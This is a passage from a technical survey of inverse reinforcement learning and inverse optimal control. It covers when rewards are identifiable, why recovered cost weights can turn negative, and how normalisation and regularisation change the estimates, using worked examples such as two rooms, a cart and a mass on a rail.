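The observed choices fit both a person who likes choosing A and one who likes being in A and plans an hour ahead. A reward of 1.54 for being in A, discounted by 0.9, equals a reward of 1.39 for choosing A ($0.9\times1.54=1.39$). Some maximum-entropy methods implicitly pick one of these explanations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the formula for whole paths is analogous to a constant value function $v$, which treats the agent as short-sighted.

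### What noise in the choices adds

An exactly optimal agent reveals less than a soft-optimal one. Write $r_{AB}$ for the reward for choosing B while in room A, and similarly for the other three choices. For a person who is equally likely to pick A from either room, the advantage of choosing A over B is

$$r_{AA}-r_{AB}+\gamma(r_{AA}-r_{BA})\quad\text{in room A},$$
$$r_{BA}-r_{BB}+\gamma(r_{AA}-r_{BA})\quad\text{in room B}.$$

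If the person always picks A and is exactly optimal, both advantages must be at least zero. If the person picks A 80% of the time and is soft-optimal with $\beta=1$, both must equal $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

The two equations restrict the four unknown rewards to a two-dimensional family, with one dimension for each value of $v$, while the two inequalities only exclude part of the four-dimensional space. The equations are more informative only if the noise model and the assumed $\beta$ are right.

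### What several environments or experts add

The two explanations of the 80% figure predict different behaviour if the person becomes less patient. With $\gamma=0.5$, someone who likes choosing A still picks it 80% of the time. For someone who likes being in A, the advantage falls to $0.5\times1.54=0.77$, so they pick it 68% of the time. Observing the person's choices under both discount factors, with the reward unchanged, therefore distinguishes the two explanations.

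Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice, so the constant cannot be recovered. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not different enough for recovery if shaping the reward with one function in the first and another function in the second can produce the same result.

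That condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent rank test. Suppose two experts have the same reward but different transition probabilities $T^1$ and $T^2$ or discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The formula for $r(s,a)$ must give the same answer for both, which yields linear equations in their unknown values $v^1$ and $v^2$. For $k$ actions, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when

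$$\mathrm{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1 .$$

Here $T_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$. If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test simplifies to checking whether the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank $n-1$. In the example with two rooms, choosing A leads to A and choosing B leads to B, so every row of $T_A-T_B$ is $(1,-1)$ and the rank is 1, as required.

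Under the same simplified condition, a single expert's behaviour is enough to determine a reward that depends only on the state, provided such a reward exists. If the analyst assumes that the person cares only about which room they are in, the 80% figure alone gives the difference of 1.54.

Changing the environment can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the door between the rooms sticks, so an attempt to change rooms succeeds one time in ten, while $\gamma$ stays at 0.9. Someone who likes choosing A still picks it 80% of the time, but someone who likes being in A now picks it about 67% of the time, because a choice has less effect on where they end up. The stacked matrix for the two environments has rank 3, the required $2\times2-1$.

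This guarantee assumes that $r(s,a)$ is the same in both environments. Suppose a third person gets a reward of 1.39 for every hour they end in A. While the door works, this is the same as a reward for choosing A. When the door sticks, the expected reward for trying to enter A falls, so $r(s,a)$ changes. This person then picks A about 67% of the time, exactly as often as someone who likes being in A.

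The result of Ng and colleagues explains the match. If a reward depends on the actual next state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for any function $\Phi$ preserves the optimal behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing more of these environments cannot separate rewards that differ in this way. Changing the discount factor can separate them. With $\gamma=0.5$, the person rewarded for ending up in A picks it 80% of the time, while the one who likes being there picks it 68% of the time.

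A deadline can also help distinguish between rewards that could explain the same behaviour, as it does for the mass on a rail. Suppose the rewards stop after one last choice. Someone who likes choosing A picks it 80% of the time, but someone who likes being in the current room has no reason to prefer either option and picks A half the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give general conditions for recovering a time-independent reward over a finite horizon.

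### When more experts are not enough

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features makes recovery easier. Rolland and colleagues give a similar rank test for this case. If no combination of the features gives the same reward everywhere, a sufficiently high rank determines the reward exactly, including the additive constant. Because small errors can change a rank, Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for estimated transition probabilities.

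The observer may not need a unique reward. Economists, for instance, often want to predict how traders would respond to a new tax, which changes the traders' environment. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts in different environments also produces optimal behaviour in a third. The two observed environments must be informative about the new one, but they don't have to determine every part of the reward.

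Rolland and colleagues prove that in any environment with an *exogenous* variable, one whose next value depends only on its own current value, an observer cannot recover some parts of the reward, however many experts they observe. Weather is an example. Commuters cannot change it, so one who enjoys sunshine and one who is indifferent to it may choose the same routes in every kind of weather. Adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward leaves every choice unchanged, even if the observed commuters live in different climates. The bonus would affect choices only if a commuter could choose the weather, for example by moving to a sunnier city.

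## Where negative weights come from and what they say about the cost

Costs that produce the same behaviour can have weights that differ in sign as well as size. The mass on a rail moves the same way whether the weight on the product of position and velocity is 10 or −10. Taken literally, a negative weight in a cost means that the agent would give up something to get more of the feature. That is sometimes true, but a negative sign can also come from the software, a gap in the feature list or a wrong assumption about the form of the cost, and an analyst can test for each of these.

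### Sign conventions and arbitrary signs

If a program returns reward weights and the analyst reads them as cost weights, every sign is wrong, including the sign on effort. Solving the forward problem exposes the mistake. For the cart, a cost with weights $(-4,-1)$ has no minimum, because the cart can always lower it by moving further and faster. Multiplying both weights by −1 gives a cost that has a minimum.

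Methods that solve a set of equations with zero on the right-hand side can also return negative weights. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018), for example, takes the weights from the kernel of the recovery matrix. For the discrete-time cart, the kernel is the line through the origin and $(1,2,4)$. Numerical routines usually return a vector of length 1, which could be $(0.22,0.44,0.87)$ or $(-0.22,-0.44,-0.87)$, and the sign depends on the algorithm, not on the cart.

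A wrong overall sign flips the sign of every weight. If only some weights are negative, multiplying them all by −1 just changes which ones are negative, so the cause must be something else.

### Features the agent seeks and features the list lacks

A cyclist in training may want a high heart rate, in which case a cost function that describes the ride should give heart rate a negative weight. To test whether a negative weight reflects this preference, the analyst needs choices in which heart rate varies and everything else stays about the same. If the cyclist prefers the option with the higher heart rate, and the weight stays negative when the analyst refits on other rides, it is reasonable to conclude that the cyclist wants a high heart rate.

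Omitting a feature can also make a fitted weight negative, even when the agent doesn't seek the feature being weighted. Suppose a walker's true cost is 1 per minute plus 4 per busy road crossing, and in every recorded choice one route takes two minutes longer but avoids one crossing. The longer route has a lower cost by 2, so with $\beta=1$ the walker takes it 88% of the time. An analyst whose only feature is walking time can match this figure only with a weight of −1 per minute, as if the walker enjoyed the extra time. The fitted weight is the true weight on time plus the crossing weight times the change in crossings per extra minute: $1+4\times(-\tfrac12)=-1$.

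Adding crossings to the feature list isn't enough, because in these records every two extra minutes come with one fewer crossing, so the choices determine only the combination $2w_{\text{time}}-w_{\text{crossing}}=-2$. The analyst also needs choices between routes with equal numbers of crossings. In those choices the walker would prefer the shorter route, and the weight on time would come out positive.

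When both features are on the list but nearly parallel, noise can make either weight negative, as in the fit that returned $(-19,21)$ for true weights of $(1,1)$. The negative sign then moves from one feature to the other when the analyst refits on new recordings.

### A target in the wrong place

Analysts often measure deviations from zero, which can produce a negative weight when the agent has a different target. Suppose the cart's true cost is $4(x-3)^2+u^2$, so its target is 3, and it starts at 1. It follows $x=3-2e^{-2t}$. With the features $x^2$ and $u^2$ and an effort weight of 1, the optimality conditions require the weight on $x^2$ to be $w_1=\ddot x/x$, which is $-8$ at the start and $-2$ when the cart reaches 2. The weight is negative throughout the recording because the cart is moving away from zero.

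The drift from −8 to −2 shows that the features are wrong. Since

$$4(x-3)^2=4x^2-24x+36,$$

the missing feature is $x$ itself. With a weight $c$ on it, the condition becomes $2w_1x+c=2\ddot x$. At $x=1$ this is $2w_1+c=-16$, and at $x=2$ it is $4w_1+c=-8$, so $w_1=4$ and $c=-24$. The target is then $-c/(2w_1)=3$. The large negative weight on $x$ doesn't mean that the cart wants to go as far as possible. It only places the target to the right of zero.

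*Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case, where a target $d$ adds a linear term with coefficients proportional to $-Qd$. It gives sufficient conditions for recovering $Q$ and $R$ up to scale, and $d$ exactly. These require that the observed states at each time step do not all lie on one line (for two state variables) or one plane (for three), so the observer needs at least $n+1$ recordings for $n$ state variables. If $Q$ puts no cost on some direction, the target's position in that direction has no effect on behaviour, so the observer cannot recover it from any recording.

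### A stabilising control that no non-negative cost explains

Sometimes the features and the target are right, the data are perfect and a weight is still negative. Consider the system $\dot x=x+u$, which is unstable: without control, $x$ grows as $e^t$. The control $u=-kx$ gives $x=e^{-(k-1)t}$ from a start at 1, so any gain above 1 brings the state to zero. The cost is $\int_0^\infty(qx^2+ru^2)\,dt$, which works out to

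$$\frac{q+rk^2}{2(k-1)} .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $q/r=k(k-2)$. An observer who measures a gain of 3 infers a ratio of 3. But a gain of 1.5, which also stabilises the system, gives a negative ratio, $1.5\times(-0.5)=-0.75$.

| Gain $k$ | $\int x^2dt$ | $\int u^2dt$ | Imputed $q/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.13 | −0.94 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
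| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

The two middle columns show why the weight is negative. Raising the gain from 1.5 to 2 reduces both the accumulated squared state and the accumulated squared effort, because a stronger early correction leaves less to correct later. An agent that puts positive weight on both would therefore never choose 1.5, whatever the ratio of the weights. Above 2, a higher gain reduces deviation but takes more effort, so each gain is optimal for some positive ratio.

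Gul'ko and Novoseltseva (1975), in *The inverse optimal-control problem and a property of nonoptimal systems*, prove for linear systems that if a control law is not optimal for any quadratic criterion in a given set, some change to the law lowers all of those criteria at once. An analyst who suspects that no non-negative weights fit can therefore look for a change in behaviour that would reduce every feature total.

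Still, the gain of 1.5 is optimal in one sense. With $r=1$ and $q=-0.75$, completing the square gives

$$u^2-0.75x^2=(u+1.5x)^2-3x(x+u)=(u+1.5x)^2-1.5\,\frac{d}{dt}x^2,$$

because $x+u=\dot x$. Integrating up to time $T$,

$$\int_0^T\left(u^2-0.75x^2\right)dt=1.5\,x(0)^2-1.5\,x(T)^2+\int_0^T(u+1.5x)^2dt .$$

If the state must end at zero, the $x(T)^2$ term vanishes. The remaining integral can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when $u=-1.5x$, so this control is optimal.

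Without that requirement the cost has no lower bound. An agent that starts at 1 and does nothing pays no effort while $x$ grows as $e^t$, so its cost up to time $T$ is $-0.375(e^{2T}-1)$. After three seconds this is about −151, and it keeps falling. The imputed weight of −0.75 therefore describes the observed agent only together with the rule that the state must return to zero. It doesn't mean that the agent likes deviations. (The rule also matters at a gain of 2, where $q=0$ and doing nothing would otherwise be free.)

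A different assumption about the agent can remove the negative weight. Suppose the agent discounts future costs by $e^{-t}$. The cost of a gain $k$ is then $(q+rk^2)/(2k-1)$, which is minimized at $k=1.5$ when $q=0.75$ and $r=1$. The same gain therefore implies a weight of −0.75 if the agent does not discount and must end at zero, but +0.75 if it discounts.

Allowing the cost to include a product of state and control has a similar effect. The cost $(u+1.5x)^2$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the agent follows $u=-1.5x$. By the identity above, it differs from $u^2-0.75x^2$ only by a total derivative. But a non-negative cost of this kind exists for any linear control law, so finding one tells us nothing about the agent beyond the law itself.

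### Kalman's frequency condition

The threshold at $k=2$ is a case of a theorem from 1964. Kalman's 1964 paper considers a linear system with constant coefficients, one control and a quadratic cost, and asks which control laws are optimal. The answer depends on a quantity called the *return difference*. Cut the feedback loop at the control, send in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, and subtract from it the signal that comes back around the loop. Relative to the wave sent in, the difference is

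$$F(\omega)=1+K(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B .$$

Kalman proves that a stable control law is optimal if and only if its return difference $F$ satisfies $|F(\omega)|\ge1$ at every frequency. Engineers already used the return difference to measure how much feedback reduces the effect of component variations, so the theorem connects optimality with an older idea of good control.

For $\dot x=x+u$,

$$|F(\omega)|^2=\frac{\omega^2+(k-1)^2}{\omega^2+1}=1+\frac{k(k-2)}{\omega^2+1} .$$

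The numerator on the right is the imputed ratio $q/r$, which is non-negative for stabilising gains of 2 or more. At a gain of 1.5, $|F|$ falls to 0.5 at zero frequency, so the law fails the frequency condition. With several controls, that condition alone is no longer enough.

The condition also applies to the mass on a rail, for which the gain formulas give $q_{11}=k_1^2$ and $q_{22}=k_2^2-2k_1$ when the effort weight is 1. Here

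$$|F(\omega)|^2=1+\frac{q_{22}\,\omega^2+q_{11}}{\omega^4} .$$

If $q_{22}$ is negative, $|F|$ falls below 1 at high frequencies. The sign depends on the *damping ratio* $\zeta=k_2/(2\sqrt{k_1})$, which measures how quickly oscillations die out. Since $k_2^2=4\zeta^2k_1$,

$$q_{22}=k_1(4\zeta^2-2),$$

which is negative whenever $\zeta$ is below $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. At that value a mass released from rest overshoots its target by 4.3% of the starting distance. Any observer who sees a larger overshoot, and uses this model, will impute a negative weight on squared velocity. With $k_1=4$ and $k_2=2$, for example, the damping ratio is 0.5, the overshoot is 16% and $q_{22}=-4$. Changing $q_{12}$ doesn't help, because it has no effect on the gains.

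A negative weight on speed can appear even if the agent does not enjoy speed. A person may overshoot because of a delay in the nervous system or a muscle that responds slowly, and the model contains neither. To test this explanation, the analyst can add the delay or the muscle to the dynamics and see whether the weight becomes positive.

Rodrigues, Henrion and Fallah (2018), in *An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control Problems*, obtain the condition $k_2^2-2k_1\ge0$ as a special case of one for nonlinear systems. They look for a controller and a non-negative cost together. One of their examples is the Van der Pol oscillator, which feeds energy into small swings and removes it from large ones:

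$$\ddot x=-x+0.5(1-x^2)\dot x+u .$$

The paper shows that $u=-\dot x$ is optimal for the running cost $x^2\dot x^2+u^2$, which is never negative. For a general control $u=-k\dot x$, its formula gives a weight of $k(k-1+x^2)$ on squared velocity. With $k=0.5$, this weight is negative when $x^2$ is below 0.5 and positive above that. Near the centre, a gain of 0.5 cancels the energy that the oscillator feeds in, but a non-negative cost requires at least twice that gain. The same factor of two applies to $\dot x=x+u$, where a gain of 1 cancels the growth and a non-negative cost requires a gain of at least 2.

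### Stationary data that are not a minimum

A negative weight can also mean that the recorded behaviour is not a minimum of the recovered cost. Residual methods, including the two that Islam and colleagues analyse, check only first-order conditions, which maxima and saddle points also satisfy.

Fixing one weight at 1 can still give a cost with the wrong sign. With a gain of 1.5, the first-order conditions for $\dot x=x+u$ require only that $q/r=-0.75$. Fixing $r=1$ gives $q=-0.75$, and the observed control has the lowest cost of all controls that bring the state to zero. Fixing $q=1$ instead gives $r=-1.33$. This multiplies the cost by −1.33, so the observed control has the highest cost among those same controls. Both fits have a residual of zero.

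The second derivative of the Hamiltonian with respect to the control must not be negative. Here it is $2r$, which rules out $r=-1.33$, so checking its sign is a quick way to catch this error.

Passing the check isn't enough, however. Suppose a cart with $\dot x=u$ follows $x=\sin t$ between fixed endpoints. The first-order conditions give $w_1=-w_2$, so fixing the effort weight at 1 gives the cost $\int(u^2-x^2)\,dt$. The residual is zero for a recording of any length $T$. Now add a small bump $\varepsilon\sin(\pi t/T)$, which leaves both endpoints where they were. It changes the cost by

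$$\varepsilon^2\,\frac T2\left(\frac{\pi^2}{T^2}-1\right).$$

For a three-second recording, the bump changes the cost by $+0.145\varepsilon^2$, and the recorded path is a minimum. For a four-second recording, the bump lowers the cost by $0.77\varepsilon^2$, while a faster ripple, $\varepsilon\sin(2\pi t/T)$, raises it by $2.93\varepsilon^2$. The four-second path is therefore a saddle. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the length of the movement differs.

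Solving the forward problem with the recovered weights is the most direct test, since a solver will find the lower-cost path or report that the cost has no lower bound. Some estimators avoid the problem from the start. The estimator in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations* (2026) uses conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary. It searches for the weights together with a value function $V$ and an auxiliary function $\psi$. With unlimited data, the expert's policy is globally optimal for a cost if and only if that cost, together with some $V$ and $\psi$, solves the estimator's problem. Requiring the integral of $\psi$ to be at least 1 excludes the all-zero cost.

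Sometimes no weights, positive or negative, make the observed behaviour optimal. In the travel example of Pauwels and colleagues, where the running cost is $1+\tfrac\alpha2u^2$, the optimal speed is constant for every $\alpha$. If the observed traveller slows down halfway, no value of $\alpha$ makes the trip optimal, and a negative estimate would only indicate that the model is wrong.

### Costs that are meant to have negative weights

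Engineers use quadratic costs with negative weights on purpose. They call a cost matrix *indefinite* if it penalises some directions and rewards others. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) cites applications in mathematical finance, crowd evacuation and the automatic steering of ships. For example, a negative weight on squared distance from a fire can express an evacuee's wish to be far from it.

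Such a cost makes sense only if the forward problem has a solution, and Zhang and Ringh give exact conditions for this. Their problem has a finite horizon, and the final state has the same cost matrix $Q$ as the earlier ones. If $R$ is positive definite, the matrix

$$R+B^\top P_{t+1}B$$

must be positive definite at every step, where $P_{t+1}$ comes from running the Riccati equation backwards from $P=Q$ at the end. This matrix measures how fast the total cost curves upwards as the agent changes its control. If it has a negative direction, the agent can lower the cost without limit by moving further in that direction.

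The discrete-time cart is a simple test. It moves by $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, and its cost function adds $u_t^2$ for each move and subtracts $0.1x_t^2$ for distance from zero, so $Q=-0.1$ and $R=1$. The recursion is $P_t=-0.1+P_{t+1}/(1+P_{t+1})$. Working back from the end, $1+P$ takes the values 0.90, 0.79, 0.63, 0.32 and −1.24. Because the fifth value is negative, the problem has a solution for up to four moves but not for five.

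With five moves, the cart can go from 0 to positions 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10. The moves add $9+4+9+1+1=24$ to the cost and the positions subtract $0.1\times279=27.9$, for a net cost of −3.9. Doubling every position lowers the net cost to −15.6, and repeated doubling lowers it without limit. With four moves, any movement from 0 adds more to the cost than the positions subtract. If the cart starts at 1, its best first move takes it to 3.14, away from zero. We would expect this from an agent with a genuine negative weight on distance, whereas the system with a gain of 1.5 always moves towards zero.

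Zhang and Ringh prove that if the longest horizon has a solution, so do all the shorter ones. They also prove that $Q$ and a linear term, like the one a shifted target produces, are identifiable even if $Q$ is indefinite. For this proof, they assume that $R$ is the identity matrix, the system is controllable, $A$ is invertible, no input is redundant, the longest recordings contain at least $n+1$ time points, and the starting states cover every direction.

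Zhang and Ringh's estimator relies on a property of the value function, which is the lowest expected cost from each state onwards. For any candidate cost under which the control problem has a solution, the cost of the observed step plus the value of the next state is on average at least the value of the current state. The two are equal for the true cost, because the observed control is optimal under it. The estimator picks the cost that minimises the excess, averaged over all recordings. They turn this into a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and prove that the estimate converges to the true $Q$ as the number of recordings grows. The method requires the size of the noise in the movements and in the measurements to be known.

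Cao, Li and Wang (2026), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*, extend the theory to large populations that cooperate to minimise their total cost. In a *mean-field* model like theirs, each agent responds to its own state and to the population's average state. A negative weight can then appear although nobody seeks anything. If each of $N$ agents pays for its squared distance from the average $m$, the total is

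$$\sum_i(x_i-m)^2=\sum_ix_i^2-Nm^2 .$$

The average has a negative weight, but the total cost is never negative. The minus sign comes from expanding a square, as it did with the shifted target.

Noise that grows with the control, which Cao, Li and Wang also include, can even make a negative weight on effort legitimate. Take a single agent with $dx=u\,dt+u\,dw$, where $dw$ is random noise, and a cost of $5x^2-0.8u^2$. Under $u=-kx$, the expected cost starting from $x=1$ is $(5-0.8k^2)/(2k-k^2)$, which is 4.2 at $k=1$, 4 at $k=1.25$ and 4.27 at $k=1.5$. Effort lowers the cost directly, but it also scatters the state, and the cost of that scatter limits how hard the agent pushes. Without the noise, the agent could lower its cost without limit by pushing harder and harder in alternating directions.

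In general, $R+D^\top PD$ must be positive definite, where $D$ measures how much noise the control adds. In the example, this is $-0.8+4=3.2$. Cao, Li and Wang impose matrix inequalities to guarantee that the population's cost has a minimum, and prove that their algorithm converges to weights that reproduce the expert's feedback gains. These weights need not be the expert's own, since other weights can produce the same gains.

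### Forcing weights to be non-negative

Many analysts allow only non-negative weights, for good reasons. Yu and Wang do this and work with a strongly convex forward problem, one whose cost curves upwards in every direction. Such a problem has exactly one solution, and the maxima and saddle points described above can't occur. The restriction also builds in what the analyst already knows. If an analyst is sure that people dislike muscular effort, a fit that rewards it is wrong, however small its residual.

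Requiring non-negative weights can also reduce errors from nearly parallel features. For the measurement that gave $(-19,21)$, the best non-negative fit is $(0,2.002)$, which is much closer to the true weights $(1,1)$. Its predicted control, $(-2.002,-0.02)$, is close to the true $(-2,-0.01)$. The analyst must refit the remaining weight to get this result. Replacing −19 with zero and leaving the other weight at 21 predicts a first control component of about −21 instead of −2.

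The second weight has doubled to account for both features, so a reader could wrongly conclude from the zero that the first one doesn't matter. An error in the other direction gives $(2,0)$, which could lead to the opposite conclusion. In this example, both weights come out positive only if the second component of the measured control lies between about −0.02 and 0. With measurement errors of standard deviation 0.1, one of the two weights is zero in about nine recordings out of ten, although both true weights are 1.

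Clipping can also hide a fault in the model. For the mass with gains of $(4,2)$, the unrestricted weights are $q_{11}=16$ and $q_{22}=-4$. If the analyst requires $q_{22}\ge0$ and chooses the weights that give the nearest pair of gains, the weights become $q_{11}=13.9$ and $q_{22}=0$, with gains of $(3.73,2.73)$. The weight on position falls by 13% to compensate for the missing negative weight, and the predicted overshoot is 4.3% instead of 16%. No non-negative weights predict an overshoot closer to 16%. In the walker's case, requiring a non-negative weight on time would make it zero, which predicts that the walker takes each route half the time. Because a zero weight looks like an ordinary result, the analyst may not look for a missing feature, as they would have after seeing a negative weight.

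An analyst can tell these situations apart by fitting the weights with and without the non-negativity constraint and comparing the misfits. For the nearly parallel features, the non-negative fit misses the second measured component by 0.19, which is within the measurement error of 0.2, so the data give no reason to believe the weight is negative. For the mass, the non-negative fit misses the velocity gain by 0.73. If the observer can measure that gain to within 0.1, noise can't explain the misfit, and the analyst should question the dynamics, the features or the time horizon before reporting any weights.

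When negative weights are plausible, analysts can require the forward problem to have a solution instead of requiring every weight to be non-negative, as Zhang and Ringh's estimator does. For the discrete-time cart with four moves, this estimator would allow a weight of −0.1 on squared distance, which a non-negative fit would replace with zero. The analyst needs to know the agent's horizon, because with five moves the forward problem has no solution at that weight.

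## What normalisation and regularisation do to the recovered weights

An analyst can change the reported weights by requiring them to be non-negative. Two other choices affect nearly every published estimate. *Normalisation* selects one set of weights from those that fit the data equally well, for example by fixing one weight at 1. *Regularisation* adds a penalty or a prior to the fit, which favours some sets of weights, such as those with small values, over others that fit about as well.

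### Four ways to fix the scale

Suppose the cost for a mass on a rail has weights in the ratio 0.01 : 1 : 1 on squared position, squared velocity and squared effort. Four common rules report this cost as follows:

| Rule | Position | Velocity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight fixed at 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Unit norm (squared weights sum to 1) | 0.007 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
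| $\mathrm{tr}(R)=1$ | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows describe the same agent. The values of 100 in the top row come from dividing by a small position weight, so they are not evidence of strong preferences. They are also sensitive to errors in that weight. If it is only known to lie between 0.005 and 0.015, the two values of 100 could be anything from 67 to 200. If noise turns it into −0.01, the same division gives $(1,-100,-100)$, a cost function that rewards effort.

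The reference weight should therefore be one that the analyst knows is positive and that the data determine well. The weight on effort is often a good choice. Fixing the reference weight's value moves its uncertainty into the other weights, so it has no error bar and only the ratios to it are estimates.

Making the weights sum to 1 is also common. Liang, Hao and Mou (2023) suggest it in *A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control* for a least-squares fit that would otherwise return all zeros. The rule works well for non-negative weights, but can fail when the signs are mixed. The weights $(1,-0.9)$ sum to 0.1, so they become $(10,-9)$, and $(1,-0.99)$ become $(100,-99)$. The weights $(1,-1)$ sum to 0, so they can't be rescaled to sum to 1.

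A negative sum is worse, because dividing by it reverses every sign. The cart with its target at 3 had weights of 4 on $x^2$, −24 on $x$ and 1 on squared effort. They sum to −19, so normalising gives $(-0.21,\,1.26,\,-0.05)$. Under these weights, the cart's actual motion has the highest cost instead of the lowest.

Scaling the weights to unit norm divides by a number close to zero only if all the weights are tiny. But it leaves their overall sign undetermined and makes the optimisation problem non-convex. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (2020) points out this drawback and describes the usual choice among norms as arbitrary.

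Fixing $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of the effort matrix, avoids both problems if $R$ is positive definite. The weights in $Q$ are then relative to the average effort weight. Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, instead fix the sum of the traces of the state and control matrices. A positive semidefinite matrix has a trace of zero only if all its entries are zero, so this linear rule excludes the zero cost. But it adds numbers with different units, so the reported values depend on those units.

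Some normalisations exclude more than the zero cost. Pauwels and colleagues use an optimality test that adds a running cost $l$ to the rate of change of a function $v$, and they propose a normalisation that excludes costs that are only total derivatives. Rouot and Lasserre describe a version that sets the integral of that sum, over all states and controls, to about 1. If $l$ is a pure total derivative, a suitable $v$ cancels it exactly and the integral is zero, so the normalisation excludes that pair. It still allows adding a total derivative to a genuine cost, because $v$ can absorb it and leave the integral unchanged.

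Even when the weights are known exactly, a large weight need not have the most influence. Barron and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, simulated a mobile robot with hand-set weights ranging from 0.1 on jerk to 1,000 on coming too close to an obstacle. In one test, the robot slowed long before reaching an obstacle. At that point, deviations from the desired speed and path contributed most to the cost and the obstacle term contributed nothing, yet setting the obstacle weight to zero brought the speed back up. To explain such behaviour, they compute the direction in which each term's gradient would move the plan, instead of comparing the sizes of the terms.

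### Why the rules disagree on noisy data

If the data are exact and determine the weights up to scale, every normalisation rule that can represent those weights gives the same ratios between them. With noisy data, residual methods can give different ratios under different rules.

For the cart, the optimality conditions reduce to $w_1x=w_2\dot u$. With true weights $(4,1)$, the control should be changing at a rate of 4 when the cart is at $x=1$. Suppose an observer records this moment twice and measures rates of 2 and 6. No nonzero weights satisfy both equations. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) handles noisy data in the same way as many other residual methods, by minimising the squared violation of the conditions. Here that is

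$$(w_1-2w_2)^2+(w_1-6w_2)^2 .$$

Shrinking both weights shrinks this sum, so the analyst needs a normalisation rule. Each rule is equivalent to minimising the sum divided by a different measure of the weights' size.

| Rule | Sum divided by | Estimated $w_1/w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_2=1$ | $w_2^2$ | 4.00 |
| $w_1+w_2=1$ | $(w_1+w_2)^2$ | 4.80 |
| Unit norm | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 4.95 |
| $w_1=1$ | $w_1^2$ | 5.00 |

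With exact data, the sum is zero at the true ratio and stays zero after division. Noise makes the smallest achievable sum positive, so the choice of divisor then affects which ratio is recovered.

The same effect occurs in line fitting. Setting $w_2=1$ predicts the rate from the position and attributes all the error to the rate, which is *ordinary least squares*. Setting $w_1=1$ attributes all the error to the position. The unit norm allows for equal errors in both and measures distances perpendicular to the fitted line, which is *total least squares*. In this example only the rates contain errors, so setting $w_2=1$ recovers the true ratio. If the observer had misread the positions instead, setting $w_1=1$ would have been better.

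The estimate under the unit norm also depends on the units. If the observer measures position in centimetres but leaves velocity in metres per second, the estimated ratio for the same cart and recording changes from 4.95 to 4.00, even after conversion back to metres.

A bilevel fit avoids this problem because it compares predicted and observed trajectories. The predictions depend only on the ratio of the weights, so the choice of rule doesn't affect which ratio fits best. Another remedy is to remove the noise before estimating the cost. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* describes these as two separate tasks. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations* first estimates averages of the noise-free motion from the noisy recordings, then recovers the cost from those averages.

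### When a rule makes an ambiguous answer look unique

Suppose a walker takes the route with more trees when two routes are equally long, and the shorter route when both have the same number of trees. These choices imply that the cost weight on trees is zero or negative and the weight on distance is zero or positive, but they give no information about the trade-off between trees and distance.

If the analyst requires non-negative weights that sum to 1, the only remaining answer is 0 on trees and 1 on distance. The estimate looks fully determined and suggests that the walker doesn't care about trees. If the analyst instead requires a unit norm and allows negative weights, a quarter circle of possible answers remains, so the ambiguity is visible.

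*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves a general result for linear problems, that a normalisation can leave a single point even when the compatible costs form more than one ray. An analyst should therefore check how many solutions exist before normalising, and report a unique answer as a finding only if it was unique up to scale before normalisation.

### Normalising a reward function

Fixing the scale isn't enough when the reward can be any function of state and action. Potential shaping adds one free number for each state, so the analyst needs one extra condition per state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses conditions of the form

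$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s),$$

where the analyst chooses the action probabilities $\mu$ and the values $g$. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on one action, the condition fixes the reward for that action, which economists call an *anchor*. In John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, for example, the reward for one reference action is zero. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

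The person who picks room A 80% of the time shows how much the choice matters. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, three reasonable rules give these rewards:

| Rule | In A, choose A | In A, choose B | In B, choose A | In B, choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing B earns 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Rewards in each room sum to 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Staying put earns 0 | 0 | −13.86 | 13.86 | 0 |

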